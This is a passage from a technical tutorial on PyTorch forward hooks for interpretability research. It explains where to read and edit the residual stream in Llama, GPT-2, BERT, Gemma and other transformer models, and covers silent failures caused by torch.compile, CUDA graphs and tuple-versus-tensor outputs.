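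That switch is also useful in newer versions. The check covers only hooks that belong to a module, so global hooks don't turn the fast path off, and the printing example from the previous section could show a call to the encoder layer but none to its submodules. Attaching a hook to a module also now changes which code computes the result. The two paths may round differently, so a run with a hook can differ slightly from a run without one even if the hook changes nothing. Turning the fast path off in both runs removes this difference.

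### Experts packed into one module

Some language models replace the MLP in a block with a mixture of experts, which consists of many small MLPs (the experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token. When the transformers library added Mixtral in version 4.36, its code kept the experts in a `ModuleList` and called them separately, so each one had a name, such as `model.layers.0.block_sparse_moe.experts.3`. The library's code for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, instead stacks the weights of all experts in a layer into shared parameters on a single module. Expert 3 is a slice of a tensor there, so it has no module of its own to hook.

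This small example packs two experts, which multiply their input by 2 and by 3:

```python
class PackedExperts(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.factors = nn.Parameter(torch.tensor([2.0, 3.0]))

    def forward(self, x, chosen):
        return self.factors[chosen] * x

experts = PackedExperts()
tokens = torch.tensor([[[6.0], [6.0]]])    # two tokens
chosen = torch.tensor([[[0], [1]]])        # one expert for each
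print(experts(tokens, chosen).flatten().tolist())   # [12.0, 18.0]
print(list(experts.children()))                     # []
```

Looking up an expert by its full name raises a Python error if no such module exists. But a script that loops over `named_modules()` and hooks every name containing `experts.` will register no hooks and raise no error if nothing matches. The counting function won't reveal the problem, because it lists only modules that exist. Checking after the loop that the list of handles has the expected length will.

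A hook on the packed module still receives the tokens, the router's choices and the output. In this example, `output[chosen == 1]` gives the second expert's result, 18, but only because each token goes to one expert. Real models often send a token to several experts and add up their weighted results, so a single expert's result can't be read from the output. To get one expert's result, the researcher then has to take that expert's slice of the weights and repeat its computation on the tokens that went to it.

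When a mixture-of-experts model has separate expert modules, the code may skip an expert's call if the router sends it no tokens. That expert's hook count is then zero for the prompt. Another prompt may well use the expert, so a longer or more varied input is needed before concluding that the module is never called.

### Hooks and `torch.compile`

The causes above are visible in the model's code, but with `torch.compile`, a hook may not run even when the code shows no reason for it. The compiler traces the model's Python code, records the tensor operations in a graph, and generates faster code from that graph. Later calls reuse the compiled code. Before each reuse, PyTorch runs checks called guards to test whether the assumptions made during tracing still hold, and it recompiles if one fails.

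Earlier versions of PyTorch's compiler ignored hooks altogether, according to *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support* (Constable, 2023), a page that dates from the release of PyTorch 2.0 and remains in the version 2.14 documentation. The compiler now traces the contents of `__call__`, including the hooks. If a user registers hooks before calling `torch.compile` and doesn't change them afterwards, they should work by default.

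Hooks that change afterwards are the difficulty. By default, the setting `torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` is `True`, and PyTorch places no guards on the dictionaries that hold the hooks. This saves time on every call, but PyTorch may not notice when a dictionary changes:

```python
compiled = torch.compile(block)
compiled(x)              # the first call traces and compiles

saved.clear()
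handle = block.mlp.register_forward_hook(save_output)
compiled(x)              # saved may still be empty
block(x)                 # runs the hook
handle.remove()
```

Removing a hook can fail for the same reason. If the hook existed when PyTorch compiled the block, the compiled code may keep applying it after `handle.remove()`. An experiment meant to compare a model with and without an edit could then compare two edited runs.

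`torch.compile(block)` returns a new object and leaves `block` uncompiled, so the simplest remedy is to run experiments on `block`. If the experiments need the speed of compiled code, a researcher can instead set `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` to `False` before compiling. PyTorch then recompiles when the hooks change, but the extra guards make every call slightly slower.

Some hooks fire but slow the model down. The compiler treats certain modules, including common ones such as convolutions, as single operations and doesn't trace inside them. According to Constable, a hook on such a module causes a graph break: the compiler ends one graph before the module, which runs in ordinary Python, and starts another after it.

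Backward hooks can also fire at unexpected times. A compiled graph produces all its gradients together, so the backward hooks for a series of modules may all run after the whole graph's backward pass, and their timing can't be used to tell when PyTorch computed each layer's gradient. The page still contains a note to confirm whether backward hooks work at all, so it is sensible to compare their results with those from an uncompiled run. PyTorch 2.5 introduced a prototype called Compiled Autograd, which traces the backward pass when it runs and can record backward hooks into the graph.

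### Replaying a CUDA graph

A CUDA graph is a recording of the work that a program sends to an Nvidia GPU. During capture, the Python code runs once and PyTorch records each GPU operation and the memory addresses it uses. A replay sends the whole recording to the GPU again and saves time by skipping the model's Python code. A hook is Python code, so it runs during capture but never during a replay.

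GPU operations that the hook started during capture are part of the recording, however, and they do run again. On a machine with an Nvidia GPU, the `save_output` hook from the first section shows both effects:

```python
x = torch.tensor([[[4.0]]], device="cuda")
block(x)                              # warm-up

saved.clear()
handle = block.mlp.register_forward_hook(save_output)
graph = torch.cuda.CUDAGraph()
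with torch.cuda.graph(graph):
    block(x)                          # the hook runs here, once
handle.remove()

graph.replay()
print(len(saved), saved[0].item())    # 1 12.0

x.fill_(8.0)
graph.replay()
print(len(saved), saved[0].item())    # 1 24.0
```

The list doesn't grow during replay because `append` is a Python operation. But `clone()` copies the output on the GPU, so each replay writes a new value into the same memory. The first replay writes the MLP's output for input 4, and the second overwrites it with the output for input 8. Replays keep updating this memory even though the hook has been removed through its handle. Similarly, if a hook doubled the output during capture, every replay would double it too, and removing the edit would require capturing a new graph.

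Researchers can read activations from a replayed CUDA graph by registering a saving hook before the capture, then copying the saved tensor elsewhere after each replay, before the next one overwrites it. The hook can't print values or move them to the CPU, because the GPU doesn't compute anything during capture and CUDA raises an error if the program tries to wait for a result.

A program may use CUDA graphs even if the researcher's code never mentions them. `torch.compile` uses them with `mode="reduce-overhead"`, and vLLM uses them by default unless the user sets `enforce_eager=True`. The technique also works on non-Nvidia hardware. PyTorch 2.12, released in May (PyTorch, 2026), added `torch.accelerator.Graph`, a common interface for capture and replay on CUDA, Intel's XPU devices and other backends. Graphs have to be off if an experiment needs a hook to run on every pass.

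## Choosing a hook point for the residual stream

The residual stream is a local variable in each block's `forward` method, not a module, so a forward hook can't be attached to it directly. A typical pre-norm block returns the variable's last value, so a hook on the block can read and replace the stream between two blocks. That hook can't access the mid-block stream because the block never returns it.

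Variable names don't reliably show which value is the residual stream. In a pre-norm layer from PyTorch's fine-tuning library, `h` first holds the normalised input to attention and then, after the first addition, the mid-block stream. The layer returns a different variable, `out`. The Llama layer in transformers reuses the name `hidden_states` for nearly every intermediate value, including the outputs of the attention and MLP branches.

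### Hook points in a Llama block

The table applies to the Llama code in transformers 5. "Input of" a module means a forward pre-hook on it, and "output of" means a forward hook. The second column gives the value in the example block for input 4.

| Wanted quantity | Example | Read it at | Edit it at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream entering block `i` | 4 | input of `layers[i]` | input of `layers[i]` |
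| Normalised values that attention reads | 4 | output of `input_layernorm` | output of `input_layernorm` |
| Attention's contribution | 2 | output of `self_attn` | output of `self_attn` |
| **Mid-block stream** | 6 | input of `post_attention_layernorm` | **output of `self_attn`** |
| Normalised values that the MLP reads | 6 | output of `post_attention_layernorm` | output of `post_attention_layernorm` |
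| MLP's contribution | 12 | output of `mlp` | output of `mlp` |
| Stream leaving block `i` | 18 | output of `layers[i]` | output of `layers[i]` |
| Stream after the last block | – | input of the model's final `norm` | input of the model's final `norm` |

The two places differ only in the row for the mid-block stream. BestHub's *Analysis of LLaMA Model Architecture in the Transformers Library* describes the same order of steps in an older release, so the hook points are the same there, although some modules return a different type. In both versions `self_attn` returns a tuple, so a hook that edits attention's contribution must replace the first item and keep the rest.

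For the residual stream at the start of the model, a pre-hook on `layers[0]` is safer than a forward hook on the embedding module. Both give the same tensor in Llama, but a forward hook on GPT-2's token embedding module misses the position embeddings, which the model adds afterwards with a plain `+`.

### Adding 1 to the mid-block stream

Suppose the aim is to add 1 to the mid-block stream of the example block. The stream should go from 6 to 7, the MLP should return 14, and the block should return 21. The following code tries three hook points:

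```python
x = torch.tensor([[[4.0]]])

def add_to_input(module, args):
    return args[0] + 1

def add_to_output(module, args, output):
    return output + 1

def run_with(register, hook):
    handle = register(hook)
    try:
        return block(x).item()
    finally:
        handle.remove()

print(run_with(block.norm2.register_forward_pre_hook, add_to_input))  # 20.0
print(run_with(block.attn.register_forward_hook, add_to_output))      # 21.0
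print(run_with(block.mlp.register_forward_hook, add_to_output))       # 19.0
```

The pre-hook on `norm2` looks like the natural choice, since that is where a hook reads the mid-block stream, but it gives 20. It replaces only the argument that `norm2` receives. The variable `mid` still refers to the old tensor, with the value 6, and the last line of `forward` adds the MLP's output to that. (An in-place edit at the same point would change `mid` too.)

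A change to the mid-block stream reaches the block's output directly through the saved sum, which adds 1, and through the MLP, which adds 2. The pre-hook on `norm2` affects only the MLP route, and the hook on `mlp` affects only the direct one. A hook on attention's output affects both, because the block adds that output to the stream before saving the sum.

In a real model, an edit at the second norm is easy to mistake for a working edit because it raises no error and changes the model's answers. Later blocks receive the MLP's response to the edit but not the edit itself. The effect of a steering vector, which is meant to push the model towards some behaviour, will therefore probably look weaker than it is. A direction that the researcher tries to remove from the stream will still be there after the block.

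The other two hook points suit other questions. An edit at the second norm measures how much of an effect runs through this block's MLP, and an edit at the MLP's output measures the effect of a change that isn't in the MLP's input. Adding 1 to the whole block's output also gives 19, because the last addition is the block's final step.

### Setting the mid-block stream to a chosen value

Some experiments replace the stream instead of adding to it. In activation patching, for example, a researcher copies a value from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The block computes the mid-block stream as its input plus attention's output, so a hook on attention can return the target minus the block's input:

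```python
state = {}

def save_input(module, args):
    state["x"] = args[0]

def set_mid(module, args, output):
    return 10.0 - state["x"]

handles = [block.register_forward_pre_hook(save_input),
           block.attn.register_forward_hook(set_mid)]
print(block(x))   # tensor([[[30.]]])
for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()
```

Attention now returns 6, the mid-block stream is 4 + 6 = 10, the MLP returns 20, and the block returns 30.

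This method can miss the target in low precision. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 512 and 1,024, it can represent only multiples of 4. If an entry of the stream is 1,000 and the target is 1, the difference is −999, which PyTorch rounds to −1,000:

```python
big = torch.tensor(1000.0, dtype=torch.bfloat16)
print((big + (1.0 - big)).item())   # 0.0
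```

The stream gets 0 instead of 1. Most entries are much smaller, and so is their error, but in some models a few reach the thousands. Running the model in float32 makes the error negligible for most purposes.

It is also possible to avoid the subtraction. The block's input has two uses in `forward`: the block passes it to the first norm and adds it to attention's output. A pre-hook on the block can replace the input with the target, a pre-hook on the first norm can put the original back for attention to read, and a forward hook can then set attention's output to zero:

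```python
def swap_input(module, args):
    state["x"] = args[0]
    return (torch.full_like(args[0], 10.0), *args[1:])

def restore_input(module, args):
    return state["x"]

def drop_output(module, args, output):
    return torch.zeros_like(output)

handles = [block.register_forward_pre_hook(swap_input),
           block.norm1.register_forward_pre_hook(restore_input),
           block.attn.register_forward_hook(drop_output)]
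print(block(x))   # tensor([[[30.]]])
for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()
```

The mid-block stream is now 10 + 0, which is exact in any format that can represent the target. This works because a pre-hook on a norm changes the norm's input but not the saved copy, the same behavior that caused the wrong answer of 20. Attention still runs on the original input, so the keys and values it stores for later tokens are unchanged. To set the stream at only some token positions, the researcher replaces the input and zeroes the output at those positions.

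If the researcher can change the model's code, the simplest solution is to give the mid-block stream a module of its own:

```python
class OpenBlock(Block):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.mid_point = nn.Identity()

    def forward(self, x):
        mid = self.mid_point(x + self.attn(self.norm1(x)))
        return mid + self.mlp(self.norm2(mid))
```

A forward hook on `mid_point` can both read and edit the residual stream, and adding 1 there gives 21. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, includes a module like this in its own versions of the models and calls it `hook_resid_mid`.

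### The additive test

A researcher can check a set of hook points by arithmetic. In a pre-norm block, the input plus attention's contribution must equal the mid-block stream, and that plus the MLP's contribution must equal the output. For the example block, 4 + 2 = 6 and 6 + 12 = 18. This function captures all five values in one pass and checks both sums:

```python
def first(value):
    return value[0] if isinstance(value, tuple) else value

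def additive_test(layer, attn, norm2, mlp, run):
    got = {}

    def save_in(name):
        def hook(module, args):
            got[name] = args[0].detach().clone()
        return hook

    def save_out(name):
        def hook(module, args, output):
            got[name] = first(output).detach().clone()
        return hook

    handles = [
        layer.register_forward_pre_hook(save_in("in")),
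        attn.register_forward_hook(save_out("attn")),
        norm2.register_forward_pre_hook(save_in("mid")),
        mlp.register_forward_hook(save_out("mlp")),
        layer.register_forward_hook(save_out("out")),
    ]
    try:
        with torch.no_grad():
            run()
    finally:
        for handle in handles:
            handle.remove()

    return (torch.equal(got["in"] + got["attn"], got["mid"]),
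            torch.equal(got["mid"] + got["mlp"], got["out"]))

def test_block():
    return additive_test(block, block.attn, block.norm2, block.mlp,
                         lambda: block(x))

print(test_block())   # (True, True)
```

For a Llama layer, the arguments are `layer`, `layer.self_attn`, `layer.post_attention_layernorm` and `layer.mlp`.

Checking the two sums together is stricter than checking only that the block's input plus both contributions equals its output. That single sum would still hold if somebody had confused the attention module with the MLP, or if the block ran its branches in parallel and had no mid-block stream.

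The test can also check an edit. Because the function registers its saving hooks last, they record edited values. A correct edit of the mid-block stream leaves both sums true, while the edit at the second norm breaks both:

```python
handle = block.attn.register_forward_hook(add_to_output)
print(test_block())   # (True, True)     3, 7, 14 and 21
handle.remove()

handle = block.norm2.register_forward_pre_hook(add_to_input)
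print(test_block())   # (False, False)   4 + 2 is not 7; 7 + 14 is not 20
handle.remove()
```

The sums should use the model's own precision and order of addition. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 gives 256, because the format can't represent 257. If a researcher converts the captured tensors to float32 before adding them, the sum is 257 and the test fails even though the hook points are right. Compiled code may also round differently from ordinary PyTorch, so `torch.allclose` with a small tolerance is a better comparison there than `torch.equal`.

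### Other architectures

The table for Llama doesn't carry over to every transformer. This one gives the equivalent hook points for other model families in transformers, with names relative to the block:

| Model | Attention's contribution | MLP's contribution | Read the mid-block stream at | Edit it at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | output of `attn` | output of `mlp` | input of `ln_2` | output of `attn` |
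| BERT | output of `attention.output.dropout` | output of `output.dropout` | output of `attention.output` (normalised) | output of `attention.output` |
| GPT-J | output of `attn` | output of `mlp` | does not exist | does not exist |
| Gemma 2 and 3 | output of `post_attention_layernorm` | output of `post_feedforward_layernorm` | input of `pre_feedforward_layernorm` | output of `post_attention_layernorm` |

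GPT-2's hook points differ from Llama's mainly in name, but GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of each token's values. If a hook adds the same number to every entry of the residual stream, each later LayerNorm removes it, including the one before the logits. Adding 1 everywhere is therefore a bad way to test whether an edit works on GPT-2, because the logits will stay the same apart from rounding even if the hook is in the right place. Adding a random vector is a better test.

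#### BERT

In BERT, a post-norm model, each residual addition happens inside a small submodule. For example, `attention.output` takes attention's result and the block's input, passes the result through a linear layer and dropout, adds the input, and normalises the sum. Its output is BERT's closest equivalent to a mid-block residual stream.

A forward hook that adds 1 to the output of `attention.output` changes both the MLP's input and the saved copy, because the block uses that output for both. This avoids the problem in the example block. With the example's numbers and identity norms, the result is 21.

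A hook can also read the sum before normalisation, as the input of `attention.output.LayerNorm`. An edit there affects everything that follows, but LayerNorm rescales it first. The additive test must use this unnormalised sum, which equals the block's input plus the output of `attention.output.dropout`. The same relation holds in the second half of the block.

#### Parallel branches

GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so a block's MLP doesn't receive that block's attention output. In the example, where the block turns 4 into 14, adding 1 to attention's output therefore raises the result only to 15. An experiment that depends on attention changing the MLP's input in the same block can't be run on GPT-J, because the earliest MLP that the change can affect is in the next block.

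Pythia, a family of EleutherAI models popular in interpretability research, also has parallel branches, but with a separate norm for each. The MLP's norm is named `post_attention_layernorm`, as in Llama, but in Pythia it reads the block's input. A pre-hook copied from Llama code therefore still fires, but captures a tensor with the right shape and the wrong contents. The additive test catches this error because 4 + 2 does not equal 4.

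#### Norms after each branch

Gemma 2 and 3 apply a second norm to each branch's output before adding it to the residual stream. For attention, this norm is `post_attention_layernorm`, which takes the output of `self_attn` and produces the branch's actual contribution to the stream. With the example's input of 4, a pre-hook on `post_attention_layernorm` would receive 6 in Llama, 4 in Pythia and 2 in Gemma 2.

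The choice of hook point matters most for steering. If a hook adds a vector to the output of `self_attn` in Gemma 2, `post_attention_layernorm` rescales the sum to a standard size before the block adds it to the residual stream. Once the vector is much larger than attention's output, making it ten times larger changes the result very little. An experiment that varies the vector's strength would therefore show an effect that levels off, and the researcher might mistake the effect of the norm for a property of the model. A hook on the output of `post_attention_layernorm` adds the vector after the rescaling, so it enters the residual stream at full strength.

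For the additive test, the arguments for Gemma 2 are the modules that produce the contributions:

```python
additive_test(layer, layer.post_attention_layernorm,
              layer.pre_feedforward_layernorm,
              layer.post_feedforward_layernorm, run)
```

Misleading module names also occur outside language models. Each encoder block in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, has a module named `final_layer_norm` that normalises the MLP's input. Its output is neither the block's output nor the residual stream.

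#### Scaled contributions

Some models multiply a branch's output by a factor before adding it to the residual stream. The PyTorch layer mentioned above does this with two modules, `sa_scale` and `mlp_scale`, so a hook on either one gets exactly what its branch adds. IBM's Granite models multiply by a constant in plain arithmetic, so no module returns the product. To add 1 to the stream of a Granite model, a hook on attention has to add 1 divided by that constant to the module's output.

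#### Separate sums in vLLM

The same architecture can have different hook points in different libraries. In vLLM's version of Llama, `post_attention_layernorm` takes attention's output and the saved residual as two arguments, adds them, and returns the normalised sum followed by the sum itself. The mid-block stream is therefore the second item of that module's output.

In vLLM, a pre-hook on this norm is also the right place to edit, although it was wrong for the example block. If the pre-hook adds 1 to either argument, the norm computes a sum of 7 and passes it on to both uses, so the final total is 21. A forward hook on the norm has to change both returned items, since changing only the first leads to 20 and changing only the second leads to 19.

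The class name doesn't show which version is running. NVIDIA's training library, for example, has its own `LlamaDecoderLayer`. Printing `type(layer).__module__` shows which file the class comes from.

#### Several residual streams

Models with hyper-connections keep several residual streams, often four. Each branch reads a weighted mixture of the streams. The block then adds the branch's result to every stream, with a different weight for each, and may also mix the streams with one another. A final step combines the streams into one. The documentation of VeOmni, a library for training models, lists a transformers implementation of one variant, mHC, and faster kernels for the steps before and after each branch and for the final step.

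Suppose there are two streams, both 4, and each branch reads their average. Attention reads 4 and returns 2. If the weights for its result are 1 and 0.5, the streams become 6 and 5, so "the mid-block stream" is now a pair of numbers. Adding 1 to attention's output adds 1 to the first stream and 0.5 to the second, and no edit to that output can change one stream without the other. Returning the target minus the input also fails, because attention returns one vector and there are two targets.

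A hook on the whole block can still read and edit each stream separately if the block returns them all, usually in a tensor with one extra dimension. Code that assumes the shape (batch, sequence, width) will then index the wrong dimension. The additive test fails unless the researcher includes the weights and the mixing step, which in some variants depend on the input.

For an architecture that isn't in the table, Hugging Face's debugging tool for new models is a good start, but it always runs the model in inference mode, so it can't be used for gradients.

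### Matching hooks to `output_hidden_states`

Models in transformers can return the stream without any hooks from the user. With `output_hidden_states=True`, the result has a field `hidden_states`, which Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes as a tuple with one tensor for the embeddings and one for the output of each layer. A model with L blocks returns L + 1 tensors. The embeddings come first, so the indices are one higher than the layer numbers:

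| Entry in Llama | Value | Matching hook |
|---|---|---|
| `hidden_states[0]` | embeddings | input of `layers[0]` |
| `hidden_states[i]`, for `i` from 1 to L − 1 | stream after `i` blocks | output of `layers[i-1]`, or input of `layers[i]` |
| `hidden_states[L]` | stream after all blocks and the final norm | output of the final `norm` |

A hook on the output of `layers[5]` matches `hidden_states[6]`. An off-by-one error here is hard to notice because neighbouring entries have the same shape and often similar values.

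The last entry is an exception to the description in the documentation. A reader would expect it to be the output of the last block, and Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* describes a recording hook on each decoder block that would capture exactly that. But for Llama and most other language models, transformers replaces the last entry with the model's `last_hidden_state`, which has gone through the final norm. The following code checks this for a Llama model, `llama`, and a tokenized prompt, `inputs`:

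```python
layers, norm = llama.model.layers, llama.model.norm
outs = {}

def save_as(i):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        outs[i] = first(output).detach().clone()
    return hook

handles = [layer.register_forward_hook(save_as(i))
           for i, layer in enumerate(layers)]
with torch.no_grad():
    states = llama(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states
for handle in handles:
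    handle.remove()

last = len(layers) - 1
print(all(torch.equal(outs[i], states[i + 1]) for i in range(last)))  # True
print(torch.equal(outs[last], states[-1]))                            # False
with torch.no_grad():
    print(torch.equal(norm(outs[last]), states[-1]))                  # True
```

Hugging Face warns that `hidden_states[-1]` does not always match `last_hidden_state`, since some models process the last hidden state further before they return it. In the text encoder of CLIP, a model that relates images to captions, `last_hidden_state` has gone through the final norm but `hidden_states[-1]` has not. BERT has no final norm, so its `hidden_states[-1]` is the last block's output. The third line of output above is worth checking for each new model.

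If the last entry of `hidden_states` has already been through the final norm, overlooking this can distort a comparison between layers. A plot of the stream's size at each entry may jump at the end even though the last block did nothing unusual. The logit lens turns intermediate states into word scores by applying the final norm and then the output matrix. It would normalise the last entry twice, so its scores would not match the model's own.

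Activations from different libraries may also differ at this one index. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* describes a feature that saves intermediate activations to disk. Passing the number of layers as a layer id saves the last layer's output, but according to a note on the page, vLLM does not apply the output norm to it. The transformers entry at the same index includes the norm, so a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) that learned from one library would get differently scaled inputs from the other.

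The residual stream in GPT-2 small has 25 states, and the `hidden_states` tuple contains 12 of them: the embeddings and the output of each block except the last. Its thirteenth entry is the normalised version of the final state. A researcher needs hooks to get the other 13 states, which are the 12 mid-block states and the last block's output before normalisation.

### How nnterp checks hook points across models

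Experiments on several model families need a table like the one above for each family. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a library that keeps such a table and tests it when a model loads. It builds on NNsight, a library for reading and editing values inside a model while the original Hugging Face code runs. TransformerLens instead reimplements each architecture, which gives it consistent hook points. Dumas notes that this requires manual work for every new architecture and can introduce small numerical differences from the original model.

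nnterp renames the main modules of each model to a common scheme. GPT-2's `transformer.h` and Llama's `model.layers` both become `layers`, and the attention module is always `self_attn`. Accessors such as `layers_output[5]` and `mlps_input[5]` return a tensor whether the module itself returns a tensor or a tuple.

When a model loads, nnterp runs four checks:

1. Module outputs have the expected shapes.
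2. Attention probabilities, if the user has enabled access to them, sum to 1.
3. Interventions change the model's output.
4. Operations that skip layers preserve causality.

Since version 4.54 of transformers, Llama and Qwen layers have returned a tensor instead of a tuple. Dumas reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments and that nnterp's validation tests detected it on the first day. The tests come with the package, so users can run them on their own models with `python -m nnterp run_tests`.

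The checks would not catch the mistakes in this section. An edit that gives 20 instead of 21 keeps the right shape and changes the output, so it passes the first and third checks. The same is true of a hook on `self_attn` in Gemma 2 instead of the norm after it. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks that give no formal guarantee, and warns that subtle errors in identifying modules may remain.

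The standard scheme also does not name the norms inside a block or provide an accessor for the mid-block stream. In Llama, a user can compute that stream as `layers_input[i]` plus `attentions_output[i]`. If `attentions_output` returns the output of `self_attn`, as its name suggests, this sum would be wrong for the tested model Gemma 2. It would omit the second norm, which Gemma 2 applies to the attention output before adding it to the stream. NNsight still gives access to modules under their original names, so a user can read the input of `pre_feedforward_layernorm` instead.

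Dumas lists 26 model classes that work with nnterp, including GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. Four of them, including gpt-oss, did not yet have full support for attention probabilities. BERT is not on the list, and support for non-causal and encoder-decoder models was left for future work, so researchers who study those models have to check the hook points themselves.

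## Reading and replacing tuple and dataclass outputs

The function `first` in the additive test accepts either a tuple or a tensor because modules in the same transformers model return different types. Confusing the two types often raises an error, but sometimes it changes only part of a batch without raising one.

### What each module returns

The table lists the output types for Llama in transformers 5. Here `llama` is the complete language model, and `llama.model` is everything before the layer that computes the final word scores (logits).

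| Hook on | Type of `output` | Where the values are |
|---|---|---|
| `input_layernorm` or `mlp` | tensor | `output` |
| `self_attn` | tuple of two items | `output[0]` |
| `llama.model.layers[i]` | tensor | `output` |
| `llama.model` | `BaseModelOutputWithPast` | `output.last_hidden_state` |
| `llama` | `CausalLMOutputWithPast` | `output.logits` |

The last two types belong to the ModelOutput family of dataclasses, which are Python classes that mainly store named fields.

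The second item in the output of `self_attn` is the attention weights, or `None` if the model uses a fused attention routine that doesn't return them. Loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` makes this item a tensor. In current releases, GPT-2 also returns a plain tensor from each block and a tuple from attention, according to NNsight.

An MLP can return a tuple too. In the 4.x code for gpt-oss, it returns its result together with the router's scores.

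The number of items also varies. NextStep-1-Large includes its own *llama_model.py*, based on an older version of the Llama code. One attention method in that file returns three values: the result, `None` and the key-value cache. A hook containing `hidden, weights = output` would fail on that module, but `output[0]` works on both versions. Upgrading transformers doesn't change the return types of a model that includes its own code.

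### When decoder layers stopped returning tuples

A Llama layer used to return a tuple with the residual stream as its first item and, if the user had asked for them, the attention weights as its second. In the last releases before this changed, the tuple had one item by default, and the model's loop over the layers took item 0.

The switch to plain tensors that Dumas reported came with transformers 4.54, released on 25 July 2025 according to Hugging Face's *release notes* (2025). A fuller copy of the notes, Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, describes a refactor that moved the handling of `output_attentions` and `output_hidden_states` from the models' `forward` code to a shared utility. Layers then no longer needed to pass attention weights up to the model, which is probably why they stopped returning tuples. The notes list six breaking changes but don't include the change in the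 layers' return type.

The example loop in Hugging Face's guide to tracing outputs now reads `hidden_states = layer(hidden_states, **kwargs)`, so whatever a hook on a layer returns goes directly into the next layer.

Other model families didn't all change at the same time. In November 2025, Dumas still described a layer's output as a tensor or a tuple depending on the architecture. The library has since reached version 5.22.0, which Releasebot dates to 29 October 2026, but older experiments may well need an older release. Shared hook code should therefore handle both tensors and tuples.

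### How `output[0]` can select a prompt

Many hooks written for the old layers use `output[0]` to get the hidden states. On a tensor, the same expression selects the first item of the batch. The following code runs one such hook on two versions of the example block:

```python
class TupleBlock(Block):
    def forward(self, x):
        return (super().forward(x),)

prompts = torch.zeros(2, 3, 4)    # two prompts, three tokens, width 4
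vector = torch.ones(4)

def steer(module, args, output):
    output[0].add_(vector)        # written for a tuple

old_layer, new_layer = TupleBlock(), Block()
for layer in (old_layer, new_layer):
    layer.register_forward_hook(steer)
    print(first(layer(prompts))[:, 0, 0].tolist())
# [1.0, 1.0]   tuple: both prompts change
# [1.0, 0.0]   tensor: only the first prompt changes
```

The block turns zeros into zeros, so any 1 in the result comes from the steering vector. When the output is a tuple, `output[0]` is the whole tensor of shape (2, 3, 4). When the output is a tensor, `output[0]` has shape (3, 4) and contains only the first prompt. PyTorch broadcasts the vector over either shape, so neither case raises an error.

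With a single prompt, `output[0]` covers the entire batch, so the hook works correctly. A researcher might test it that way and then run the experiment in batches of 32, where the hook steers only the first prompt in each batch. The average effect would be about 1/32 of its true size, and the steering vector would seem to barely work.

Whether the mistake raises an error depends on how the hook uses `output[0]`:

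| Code written for a tuple | Result on a tensor of shape (2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|
| `output[0].add_(vector)` | changes only the first prompt, without an error |
| `saved.append(output[0])` | saves only the first prompt, without an error |
| `output[0][:, -1] = 0` | zeroes the wrong values, without an error |
| `output[0][:, -1, :] = 0` | raises an `IndexError`, because `output[0]` has only two dimensions |
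| `return (output[0] + vector,) + output[1:]` | raises a `TypeError`, because Python can't join a tuple and a tensor |
| `return (output[0] + vector, *output[1:])` | the hook finishes, but the next module receives a tuple and raises an error |

The third row is wrong even for a single prompt. The code should zero the last token's whole vector, but on a tensor of shape (3, 4), `[:, -1]` selects the last of the four values for every token. With the final colon, as in the fourth row, `[:, -1, :]` raises an error instead of silently zeroing the wrong values.

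A hook written for tensor outputs usually fails immediately on the older tuple outputs. For example, `output + vector` raises a `TypeError`. But `return output * 2` runs without an error, because multiplying a Python tuple by 2 repeats its items. The hook then returns two copies of the original tensor, and the older model uses the first, so the edit has no effect.

Comparing a batch with the same prompts run one at a time reveals the `output[0]` error:

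```python
def batch_matches_single(layer, prompts):
    together = first(layer(prompts))
    alone = torch.cat([first(layer(p[None])) for p in prompts])
    return torch.allclose(together, alone)

print(batch_matches_single(old_layer, prompts))   # True
print(batch_matches_single(new_layer, prompts))   # False
```

On a real model, the prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that padding doesn't affect the comparison. Low-precision models also need a larger tolerance, because their rounding can depend on the batch size.

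### Returning a tuple the caller can use

Python tuples are immutable, so a hook that computes new hidden states has to build and return a new tuple. The expression `(new, *output[1:])` builds one for an output tuple of any length. A one-item tuple needs the comma in `(new,)`, because `(new)` is just the tensor.

Returning a bare tensor from an attention module can fail silently. A Llama layer unpacks attention's output into two variables, and Python can unpack a tensor too, by splitting it along the batch dimension. This variant of the example block does the same:

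```python
class PairAttention(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return 0.5 * x, None

class PairBlock(Block):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.attn = PairAttention()

    def forward(self, x):
        attn_out, _ = self.attn(self.norm1(x))
        mid = x + attn_out
        return mid + self.mlp(self.norm2(mid))

pair_block = PairBlock()
two = torch.tensor([4.0, 8.0]).view(2, 1, 1)      # two prompts
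print(pair_block(two).flatten().tolist())         # [18.0, 36.0]

handle = pair_block.attn.register_forward_hook(
    lambda module, args, output: output[0])
print(pair_block(two).flatten().tolist())         # [18.0, 30.0]
handle.remove()
```

The hook returns attention's result without changing any numbers, yet the second prompt's output falls from 36 to 30. Attention computes 2 for the first prompt and 4 for the second. Python assigns the 2 to `attn_out` and the 4 to `_`, which the block ignores. The block then adds the first prompt's 2 to both prompts. For the second prompt, this gives 8 + 2 = 10, and the MLP adds 20 to make 30.

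With one prompt or three, the unpacking raises a `ValueError` because the number of prompts doesn't match the number of variables. A batch of two is therefore a poor test of this hook, although it is enough to expose the `output[0]` error. Three different prompts expose both errors if the researcher also compares the batch's results with those from running each prompt alone.

A hook on an attention module should keep the second item of the module's output, even though the layer discards it. When a user requests attention weights, transformers attaches its own forward hooks, which Hugging Face says take the second output of each attention module by default. If an earlier hook has dropped or reordered the items, the recorded weights may be wrong or missing.

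Modules with the same name can also return different types in different libraries. In transformers, Llama's output projection `o_proj` is an ordinary linear layer that returns a tensor. vLLM's attention code contains the line `output, _ = self.o_proj(attn_output)`, so a hook that replaces the output of `o_proj` there has to return two items.

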